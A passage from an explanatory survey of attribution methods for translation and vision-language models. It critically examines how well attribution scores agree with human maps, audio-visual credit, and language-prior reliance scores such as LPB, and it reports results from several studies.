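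1. Take a trained translation model, the teacher, and use an attribution method to score every source word for every word of a translation.
2. Train a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs, with these scores built into its attention.
3. Give the student new sentences with their maps, and measure the quality of its translations.

They measure quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. The table gives the German–English results when they multiplied the scores into the encoder, the part of the student that processes the source sentence. Marian and mBART are the two teachers. In the last column, the student had to reproduce Marian's translation instead of a human one.

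| Attribution method | Marian, human translation | mBART, human translation | Marian's own translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 26.1 | 54.6 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 | 74.2 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 32.2 | 70.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 | 67.3 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 | 59.7 |

Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much another token's vector changes. Gradient SHAP averages gradients over random baselines and random points between those baselines and the real input. Random maps lowered the German–English score by 2.8 points, so the good maps carry useful information.

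It is less clear that the maps carry information about the teacher's reasoning. Each map has a column for every word of the translation that the student has to produce, so it reveals the translation's length and roughly which source word each position corresponds to. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the student has this advantage and use the scores only to compare methods. But the comparison may favour maps that reveal the most about the translation, even if they are less faithful to the teacher.

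Another of their experiments supports this worry. They trained a small network to predict each method's map from the source sentence and its translation. The better the network identified the three highest-scoring source words, the more the method's maps helped the student, with correlations of about 0.88 to 0.97. A faithful map could be hard to predict, for example if the teacher relies on an odd cue in a few sentences, and would then probably do badly in this test.

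Converting the scores also puts some methods at a disadvantage. For integrated gradients, Nourbakhsh and colleagues took the length of each token's score vector, which removes the signs, and rescaled the lengths to run from 0 to 1. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against the converted scores than against the original ones.

Where the maps enter the student also matters. In cross-attention, where a translation model matches output words to source words, they rarely helped and often did harm. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the maps no longer fit once the student writes a word other than the expected one. If so, the ranking of methods depends partly on how the student uses the maps.

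### Comparing image maps with human attention

For images, researchers compare two heat maps. One measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. With n patches and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between patch i's rank in the human map and its rank in the model's map. The result is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and around 0 for unrelated orders.

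The other measure is Normalized Scanpath Saliency (NSS). It takes the places that people marked most strongly and averages how far the model's scores there stand above the mean score, in standard deviations:

NSS = (1/|B|) Σ (Rᵢ − μ) / σ, summed over the places i in B

B is the set of strongly marked places, Rᵢ is the model's score at place i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the whole picture.

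Suppose the question is whether the dog on the sofa is asleep, and a method gives these scores, which have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 5:

| Patch | Human rank | Score | Rank of score | (Score − 7) / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Dog's body | 2 | 14 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Sofa | 3 | 6 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Wall | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1.4 |

Only the first two ranks differ, each by 1, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8, which means the method gets the order mostly right. If B contains only the dog's head, the NSS is 0.2 because the method's highest score is in the wrong place.

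Shen used both measures to test GLIMPSE, the method that combines attention with gradients, on VQA-HAT, a dataset of questions about pictures with heat maps made by people. Shen used open-ended questions that had maps from at least three people and averaged those maps. The model was Qwen2.5-VL 32B, and B was the top 5% of the human map.

| Method | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.485 | 0.015 |
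| Attention Rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 |
| TMME, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 |
| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 |

Grad-CAM uses gradients at the final layer. TMME multiplies attention weights by their positive gradients and passes the results through the layers, and GLIMPSE builds on TMME. GLIMPSE's scores agree best with people's maps by both measures, but a rank correlation of 0.25 is still low. Shen doesn't report how closely the people's maps agreed with one another, so it is hard to judge how low.

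GLIMPSE's agreement also depends heavily on the extra weight it gives to later layers. Without this weight, the NSS falls from 1.014 to −0.210 and the rank correlation from 0.250 to −0.167. Shen reports the best-performing settings, and the experiments on those settings used the same two measures. Some of the agreement may therefore come from choosing a method that produces maps resembling human ones.

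An earlier study of VQA-HAT used a method that searches for important regions by altering the image. It found a rank correlation of −0.20 and concluded that vision-language models use very different regions from people. Shen argues that the method caused this result and that GLIMPSE shows more accurately which regions models use. The two studies used different models and perhaps different questions, so the gap between their results could have several causes. More importantly, a higher correlation favours GLIMPSE only if the model uses the same regions as people, and the earlier study concluded that models do not.

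### When a model uses something no person would mark

Suppose two models both write "dog" for the photograph of the dog on the sofa. The first depends on the patch showing the dog. The second learned from photographs in which nearly every sofa had a dog on it, so it would write "dog" for an empty sofa too.

A person who marks the source of "dog" draws the same box around the dog for both models. Faithful scores, however, should highlight the dog for the first model and the sofa for the second. A method that highlights the dog for both models agrees perfectly with the person but is wrong about the second model.

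Agreement with human alignments is therefore evidence that a method's scores are plausible, but it can't establish that they are faithful. Disagreement doesn't prove that the method has failed. For the second model, a high score on the sofa would be the most useful result, because it would show that the model may name dogs that aren't there.

Some disagreements are harmless. In one of Shen's examples, the model is asked what type of tennis court a picture shows and correctly answers clay. People marked the player, while GLIMPSE highlights the orange surface and the lines, which seem like better evidence. In another, the model says that people in a boat are rowing backward. The human map covers the boat, while GLIMPSE highlights the oars and the splash.

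Other disagreements may reveal a mistake by the model. The model described a men's restroom as unisex, and GLIMPSE highlighted the sinks more than the urinal. Shen concludes that the model gave too little weight to the one feature that could settle the question. But the answer mentions urinals, so the model had evidently detected them and may have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. A map of important regions can't show whether a model overlooked an object or misjudged what it implied.

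Human alignments can still be informative on average. Shen also ran a removal test in which the human maps decided which patches to remove or restore. Over the first 30% of patches, the results were:

| Source of the ranking | Deletion ↓ | Insertion ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | 0.589 | 0.502 |

The human maps predicted the effects of removal better than every attribution method in the comparison, although the people who made them knew nothing about the model. On these questions, the model apparently depended largely on the regions people considered important, so there is some reason to suspect a method that gives most of its credit to other regions on such questions.

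This reasoning is weakest when a model takes a shortcut, which is when people most need an explanation. The human map then no longer describes what the model uses, so a method that imitates human maps will hide the shortcut.

### Words for sounds and their sources

Cascone and colleagues compared MALT, which splits a word's logit among its sources, with human labels of sound events in videos from LU-AVS. Annotators had labelled 78 kinds of event in LU-AVS and marked when each one occurred. The selected videos contained 385 events. A program used synonyms and grammar to match words in the nine models' captions to the labels.

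One would expect the picture to matter more for words that name the source of a sound, such as "baby", and the soundtrack to matter more for words that describe the sound, such as "crying". These are the shares of the logit:

| Model | Video, source words | Video, sound words | Audio, source words | Audio, sound words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 41% | 26% | 5% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 33% | 21% | 5% | 8% |
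| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 23% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 25% | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 29% | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| Ola-7B | 22% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 27% | 15% | 8% | 12% |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B | 39% | 30% | 1% | 2% |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 39% | 29% | 0% | 1% |

In all nine models, video's share was larger for source words than for sound words, and audio's share was larger for sound words. Some of the audio differences were only 1 or 2 points, but all nine were in the same direction, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

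Sound words often come later in a caption, which could affect the shares. Cascone and colleagues checked for this by reweighting the words so that both groups had the same distribution of positions. When they matched the sound words to the positions of the source words, the audio difference remained in all nine models. When they did the reverse, it remained in eight, and in the ninth the two groups tied.

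The scores agree less well with human alignments on which source contributed more. A person would probably link "crying" to the soundtrack, but video had a larger share than audio for sound words like this in every model. Audio contributed more than video to 40% of sound words in Ola-7B, 19% in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and almost none in the two video-SALMONN models.

This could mean that the models rely too much on the picture, or that MALT attributes too much to it. The result could also be reasonable, because a video of a crying baby usually shows the baby crying. The labels record that the event happened, but not whether a viewer would recognize it by sight or by sound.

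The test also doesn't use the marked times. If a baby cries from the fourth second to the ninth, one could check whether the audio positions for those seconds received most of the audio credit. Cascone and colleagues compare only the total credit for each modality, so a method could credit the wrong part of the soundtrack and do just as well.

### Tests with a known source

A better test needs examples in which only one source could have supplied the word. Researchers can create these by controlling the input. In the earlier counterfactual test, for example, they added a hospital marker to chest X-rays and trained the classifier to depend on it.

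Ferrando and colleagues did something similar for text by trying to make a translation model stop using its source. They inserted a marker for an unknown word into the partial translation and kept the cases where this turned a reasonable translation into one almost unrelated to the reference. In those cases, ALTI+ gave the source sentence a much smaller share of the contribution. This is the expected result if the model had stopped using the source, but a bad translation alone doesn't prove that it had.

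The soundtrack swaps by Cascone and colleagues, described earlier, control the source more directly. The researchers chose the 25 pairs of clips by hand. Each clip had no speech and one labelled event lasting at least ten seconds, and the two events in a pair were clearly different.

With two swaps for each pair, there were 50 mixed videos. The table gives the average contributions, in logit units, to words for the event that was only in the soundtrack:

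| Model | Captions mentioning the heard event | Matched words | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 28 of 50 | 43 | 0.00 | 5.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 26 of 50 | 35 | 0.09 | 5.04 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 16 of 50 | 26 | −0.49 | 7.65 |
| Ola-7B | 27 of 46 | 39 | −0.04 | 4.46 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 30 of 48 | 42 | −0.17 | 5.94 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 14 of 50 | 20 | 10.40 | 16.94 |
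| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 2 of 50 | 3 | 1.10 | 10.61 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B | 2 of 50 | 2 | 3.35 | 0.83 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | 3 of 50 | 3 | 3.93 | 1.74 |

Cascone and colleagues don't interpret results from fewer than five words, which excludes the last three models. In five of the other six, the video contribution was close to zero, a test that a method that always favoured the picture would have failed. Words for the event in the picture had a larger video contribution in all nine models, so MALT doesn't simply favour audio when the two sources conflict.

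The three excluded models almost never mentioned the swapped sound, so the test can't evaluate MALT's audio scores for the models that seem to use sound least. In the two video-SALMONN models, video contributed more than audio to the few matching words. Five words are too few to tell whether MALT was wrong or the models had guessed those words from the picture.

The result for MiniCPM-o 4.5 is also difficult to interpret. Its video contribution of 10.40 is more than half its audio contribution, even though the picture didn't show the event. Some of the video contribution could come from information the model had copied from the audio into video positions, but the test can't confirm that.

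The swaps don't single out MALT as the best method either. For three of the models, Cascone and colleagues also tested AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit. The table shows how often each method gave audio the higher score for a heard word:

| Model | MALT | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | 96% | 96% | 81% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 90% | 100% | 80% |

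AttnLRP did at least as well as MALT on all three models. There were only 20 heard words for MiniCPM-o 4.5, so the difference between 90% and 100% is two words.

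## Answers that come from learned expectations rather than from the image

A model shown a photograph of a green banana and asked "What colour is the banana?" may answer "yellow", because bananas in its training data were usually yellow. The language prior is the answer a model would give from the text alone, because of patterns it learned in training.

The prior is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and not in the input. The weights stay the same in every run that an attribution method compares, so no token can get credit for the prior itself. The scores can only show which words trigger it. In the earlier banana example, adding "banana" to "colour" lowered the log-probability of "green" by 1 nat. In a model trained only on unripe bananas, "banana" might get a positive score for "green".

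Rewording the text can weaken the prior even when the picture stays the same. In one example from *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), a rewording with the same meaning lowered the prior probability of "blue" from over 99.99% to 88%, and the model's answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". The prior still favoured "blue", but its odds had fallen from over 10,000 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so much weaker evidence from the picture could outweigh it.

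Ordinary training often does little to discourage models from relying on learned expectations. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares the best possible model that uses the images with the best possible model that ignores them. With the usual training loss, their losses differ by the mutual information between the image and the answer, given the question, which is small if the question's wording usually determines the answer. At least one of five commercial models answered 46% of the paper's test questions correctly without the image. Across ten subject areas, the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

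### Reading the image and still following the prior

An answer that matches the prior doesn't prove that the model failed to read the image. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They measured what they call the margin, which is the logit of the answer the image supports minus that of the answer the prior supports.

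Eleven open models gave the answer that matched the image in 64–82% of these conflicts. In November 2026, three leading models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, did so in 90–95%.

In LLaVA-NeXT, turning only the contradicting object grey lowered the margin by 0.83 logits. Turning an equally large area elsewhere grey changed it by at most 0.13 logits in any model. Image information reached the answer at about the same depth in the network whether or not the picture agreed with the prior. Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that models still process the picture as usual when they follow the prior, rather than switching to a separate process that skips it.

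It therefore helps to score both candidate answers. If the patch showing the eagle raises "eagle" and lowers "parrot", but the model still writes "parrot", the model used the patch but its learned expectation of a parrot outweighed it. If the patch affects neither word, the model may not have recognized the bird.

### Tests with pictures that contradict expectations

A wrong answer about a strange picture can have causes other than the prior. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, try to rule these out with four stages. For a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, they test whether the model:

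1. knows that the real statue holds a torch
2. can recognize the statue in the altered picture
3. accepts that the statue holds a sword when a text description says so as well
4. accepts it from the picture alone.

The fourth stage measures reliance on the prior, and only a model that passes the first three stages goes on to it. LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B both passed it in about 21% of all cases. Among the cases where they had passed the earlier stages, LLaVA passed 42% and InstructBLIP only 15%. The two models failed for very different reasons, despite their similar overall results.

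These are old models, and GPT-4o already scored 90% in 2024. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) introduces a newer benchmark that pairs ordinary pictures with altered ones in five areas, including medical imaging.

### The language prior bias score

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, from November 2026, turns reliance on the prior into a score for each answer, called language prior bias (LPB). It covers questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". The value of a coalition S is

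v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_none) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S)

Here p_text is the model's answer distribution given only the text, p_none is the distribution with the question and image hidden, and p_S is the distribution given only the inputs in S. A positive value means that S brings the model closer to its text-only answer, and a negative value means that S moves it further away.

The method then computes a Shapley value φ for each question token and each region of the image. It keeps the signs and averages the values for each modality:

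φ̄_T = (1/N_T) Σ φᵢ over the N_T question tokens

φ̄_V = (1/N_V) Σ φᵢ over the N_V image regions

LPB = φ̄_T − [ln(1 + exp(−φ̄_V)) − ln 2]

The bracketed term is zero when the image's average score is zero, and it grows as the image shifts the answer away from the prior. A lower LPB therefore means that the model moved further from its text-only answer.

The formula is meant to count the image score only when the image opposes the prior. For small scores, however, it counts the image score either way, because the bracket is close to −φ̄_V/2 whether φ̄_V is positive or negative. This has little effect on how answers are ranked, since a version that ignores positive image scores gives almost the same order (rank correlation of at least 0.9965 for every model).

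### Why the text has a built-in advantage

The text-only answer is the reference point, so the coalition with all of the text and no image has a KL divergence of zero from p_text. No other coalition can have a higher value.

To see what follows, treat the whole question as one input and the whole image as another. Their Shapley values are

text score = ½[v(text) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(image)]

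image score = ½[v(image) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(text)]

Because v(none) is zero and v(text) is the maximum, the first half of the text score can't be negative and the second half of the image score can't be positive. The text score minus the image score equals v(text) − v(image), so the text score can never be lower. A positive text score therefore partly results from the definition.

Suppose the question is "Is the banana yellow?" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% from the text alone. With both inputs hidden, or with only the photograph, it gives 50%. Then v(text) is 0.37 and v(image) is 0. Here are three possible results when the model has both inputs:

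| | Green banana, model follows the prior | Green banana, model answers correctly | Yellow banana, model answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 80% | 10% | 99% |
| v(both) | 0.33 | −1.39 | 0.22 |
| Text score | 0.35 | −0.51 | 0.30 |
| Image score | −0.02 | −0.88 | −0.07 |
| LPB | 0.34 | −1.04 | 0.26 |

LPB clearly separates the two answers about the green banana, but the correct answer about the yellow banana scores almost as high as the wrong answer about the green one. The photograph of the yellow banana gets a negative score because it makes the model more certain than the text alone did, and any departure from the text-only distribution counts as moving away from the prior.

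In the middle column, the question also has a negative score, because the photograph can't lead the model to answer "no" without the question. The text average therefore includes part of the photograph's effect, so the two averages don't cleanly separate using the photograph from guessing.

The method hides image tokens by masking attention to them, which doesn't fully reproduce a run without an image, so the advantage is slightly less exact in practice. On 100 questions, the KL divergence between the two averaged 0.37 nats, compared with 1.38 to 3.27 nats for the five other replacements, which included black and blurred pictures.

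### How well the score predicts mistakes

The main test used 842 statements about pictures from the fourth stage of VLind-Bench. Nine models judged each statement true or false. Across all 7,578 answers, LPB had a rank correlation of −0.568 with correctness. Accuracy fell from 96% in the tenth of answers with the lowest LPB to 15% in the tenth with the highest.

Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher LPB than a randomly chosen right one. It was 0.835; guessing would give 0.5.

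Much of this success follows from the choice of questions. When a question has two possible answers and the text-only answer is wrong, a model is right only if it departs from that answer, which is what LPB measures. Checking whether the model gives the same answer with and without the picture would achieve much of the same success.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, AUROC was only 0.631 on POPE and 0.640 on VQAv2, two ordinary benchmarks of questions about photographs. These figures better indicate how the score would perform when nobody knows whether the prior is right.

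Some mistakes may also have come from poor visibility, because the researchers shrank most images to at most 160 pixels on the longer side. All nine models judged the same 842 statements, so the test didn't exclude cases where a model would have failed an earlier stage.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* also warns against ranking models by their average LPB, because the scale depends on each model's own text-only answers.

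Seq2SHAP trains a small network to predict the Shapley values from the model's internal vectors. For each question, it needs one ordinary run of the model, one text-only run and one pass through the small network, which together take 0.13 seconds. KernelSHAP, the regression method described earlier, took 1,500 model runs and 23.37 seconds per question, so Seq2SHAP is 187 times faster.

The resulting LPB scores correlated with the KernelSHAP scores at 0.989 and 0.991 on two sets of questions. This is impressive, but the small network also receives the KL divergence between the text-only answer and the full answer, which largely determines what the Shapley values must add up to. The correlations are for the overall score, so they don't show that the scores for individual words are equally accurate. KernelSHAP with only 200 runs did slightly better and took 3.30 seconds, so researchers who need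 just a few scores may not need Seq2SHAP.

The researchers also fine-tuned eight models on ordinary VQAv2 questions to give correct answers with a low LPB. Accuracy on the VLind-Bench statements was on average 4.5 percentage points higher than after the same training without LPB. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, moved much further from its text-only answers (LPB fell from −0.031 to −0.518) without becoming more accurate (62.6% before, 62.2% after).

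Even the gains call for caution, because training a model to depart from its prior should help on statements where the prior is usually wrong but could hurt where the prior is right. Checking this would require testing the same models on ordinary pictures as well.

For each of the 374 statements that Qwen3-VL-8B had misjudged, a third experiment searched for an instruction that lowered LPB. A typical instruction it found was "Respond only with evidence you can directly see in the image". The search corrected 113 answers (30.2%), while a fixed, neutral instruction corrected 7 (1.9%).

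With only two possible answers, changing a wrong answer always corrects it. The search ran only on wrong answers, so the result doesn't show how many right answers it would have made wrong.

### Right answers that don't need the image

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* acknowledges that LPB is meaningful only when the correct answer requires information from the image. A model asked "What color is associated with stop signs?" should answer from general knowledge. The words would get nearly all the credit and LPB would be high, even though the model is behaving as it should.

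A picture of a blue stop sign could test whether a model uses the image when the question calls for it. The model should still answer "red" to a general question about the colour of stop signs, but "blue" to "What colour is this stop sign?"

When a model correctly answers "yellow" about a yellow banana, it is hard to tell whether it used the photograph. The photograph's gain could be near zero because the model ignored it, or because the model used it but the text had already made "yellow" likely. *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise treats answers given without using a supplied image as undetectable from outside the model.

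High accuracy also doesn't show that a model used the image. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model to answer questions about chest radiographs without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

A better test is to keep the question and swap in a similar picture with a different correct answer, such as a green banana. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) includes this kind of swap among its six image conditions for medical questions. If the answer changes to "green", the model used the colour in the picture. If it stays "yellow", one can also score "green" to check whether the picture had any effect.

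Comparisons with a text-only answer also depend on how the researcher withholds the image. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out. A model can therefore have more than one text-only answer, and LPB could depend on which one is used as the reference.

A model may use an image poorly even when the image affects its answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studies models that check proposed answers to medical questions. After the researchers replaced each image with its closest match among the other images, the models still accepted nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers they had accepted before. The image affected some decisions but did little to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

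### An image that makes the judgement worse

Sometimes an image clearly makes the answer worse. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, asked five vision-language models to rate about 2,100 English words on how concrete they are, from 1 to 5, and how easily they bring an image to mind, from 1 to 7. The question was always about the word, but some prompts also included a blank picture or a photograph found by searching for that word.

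The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's error compared with human ratings (the root mean square error, in points on the scale):

| Words | No image | White image | Photograph from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Concrete | 1.14 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| Hard to picture | 1.64 | 1.65 | 2.34 |
| Easy to picture | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Photographs improved the ratings for concrete and easily pictured words but made the other ratings worse. They tended to raise the ratings, as if having a picture of something made the word more concrete.

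Jiang and colleagues used integrated gradients to examine the word "nature", which people rated 2.92 for concreteness. With a white image, the model answered 3, and the image received 0.2% of the total absolute attribution. With a photograph from Wikimedia, the model answered 5, and the image received 9.9%. The model's error relative to the human rating rose from 0.08 to 2.08.

The larger share suggests that the photograph influenced the answer, but it doesn't show that the influence was harmful. The two percentages are also for different outputs, "3" and "5". This is a single example, and Jiang and colleagues used only 8 steps between the baseline and the real input, fewer than the method usually needs.

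A more direct test is to score the reference answer with and without the photograph. If the photograph lowers the log-probability of "3", it has made the best available rating less likely. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* describes a version of its score that does this by replacing the text-only answer with the correct one. This requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't flag mistakes on new questions.

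Photographs also influence people's ratings, but much less than they influence Qwen2.5-VL's. When 50 people rated 500 of the words, their error for words that are hard to picture rose from 1.24 with a white image to 1.43 with a photograph. Qwen2.5-VL's error on the same words rose from 1.62 to 2.32.

Telling Qwen2.5-VL to focus on the word reduced its errors for words that are hard to picture but increased them for concrete words. A general instruction to rely less on images can therefore also remove useful information.

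### A clinical report that contradicts the scan

In medicine, the misleading input may be text written by a person. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) gave six open models chest radiographs or eye scans with clinical notes and asked for a yes-or-no diagnosis. They then swapped in either the notes or the image from a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

Replacing the text changed many correct answers to wrong ones. For Qwen-2 VL on chest radiographs, the rate was above 75%. Replacing the image usually had little effect. The models were also overconfident in many of the errors the misleading text caused.

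A contribution score would probably attribute most of the gain to words such as "pneumonia" in the report. That would correctly describe what raised the probability of "yes", but it wouldn't show whether the model should have trusted the report. Real reports often contain a radiologist's conclusion, which may be more reliable than the model's reading of the scan.

The scoring in this experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Restrepo and colleagues always counted the original patient's diagnosis as the correct answer, so to be right, a model had to follow whichever input, image or text, they hadn't replaced.

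Many of the models also did badly with images alone, so some may have followed the report because they couldn't read the scan. To separate these explanations, one could first select scans that a model diagnoses correctly without a report, much as VLind-Bench checks recognition first. Adding a false report to those scans would show how often the text overrides a finding that the model can read. The prompt should also state whether the model should diagnose from the scan or point out that the report and scan disagree.
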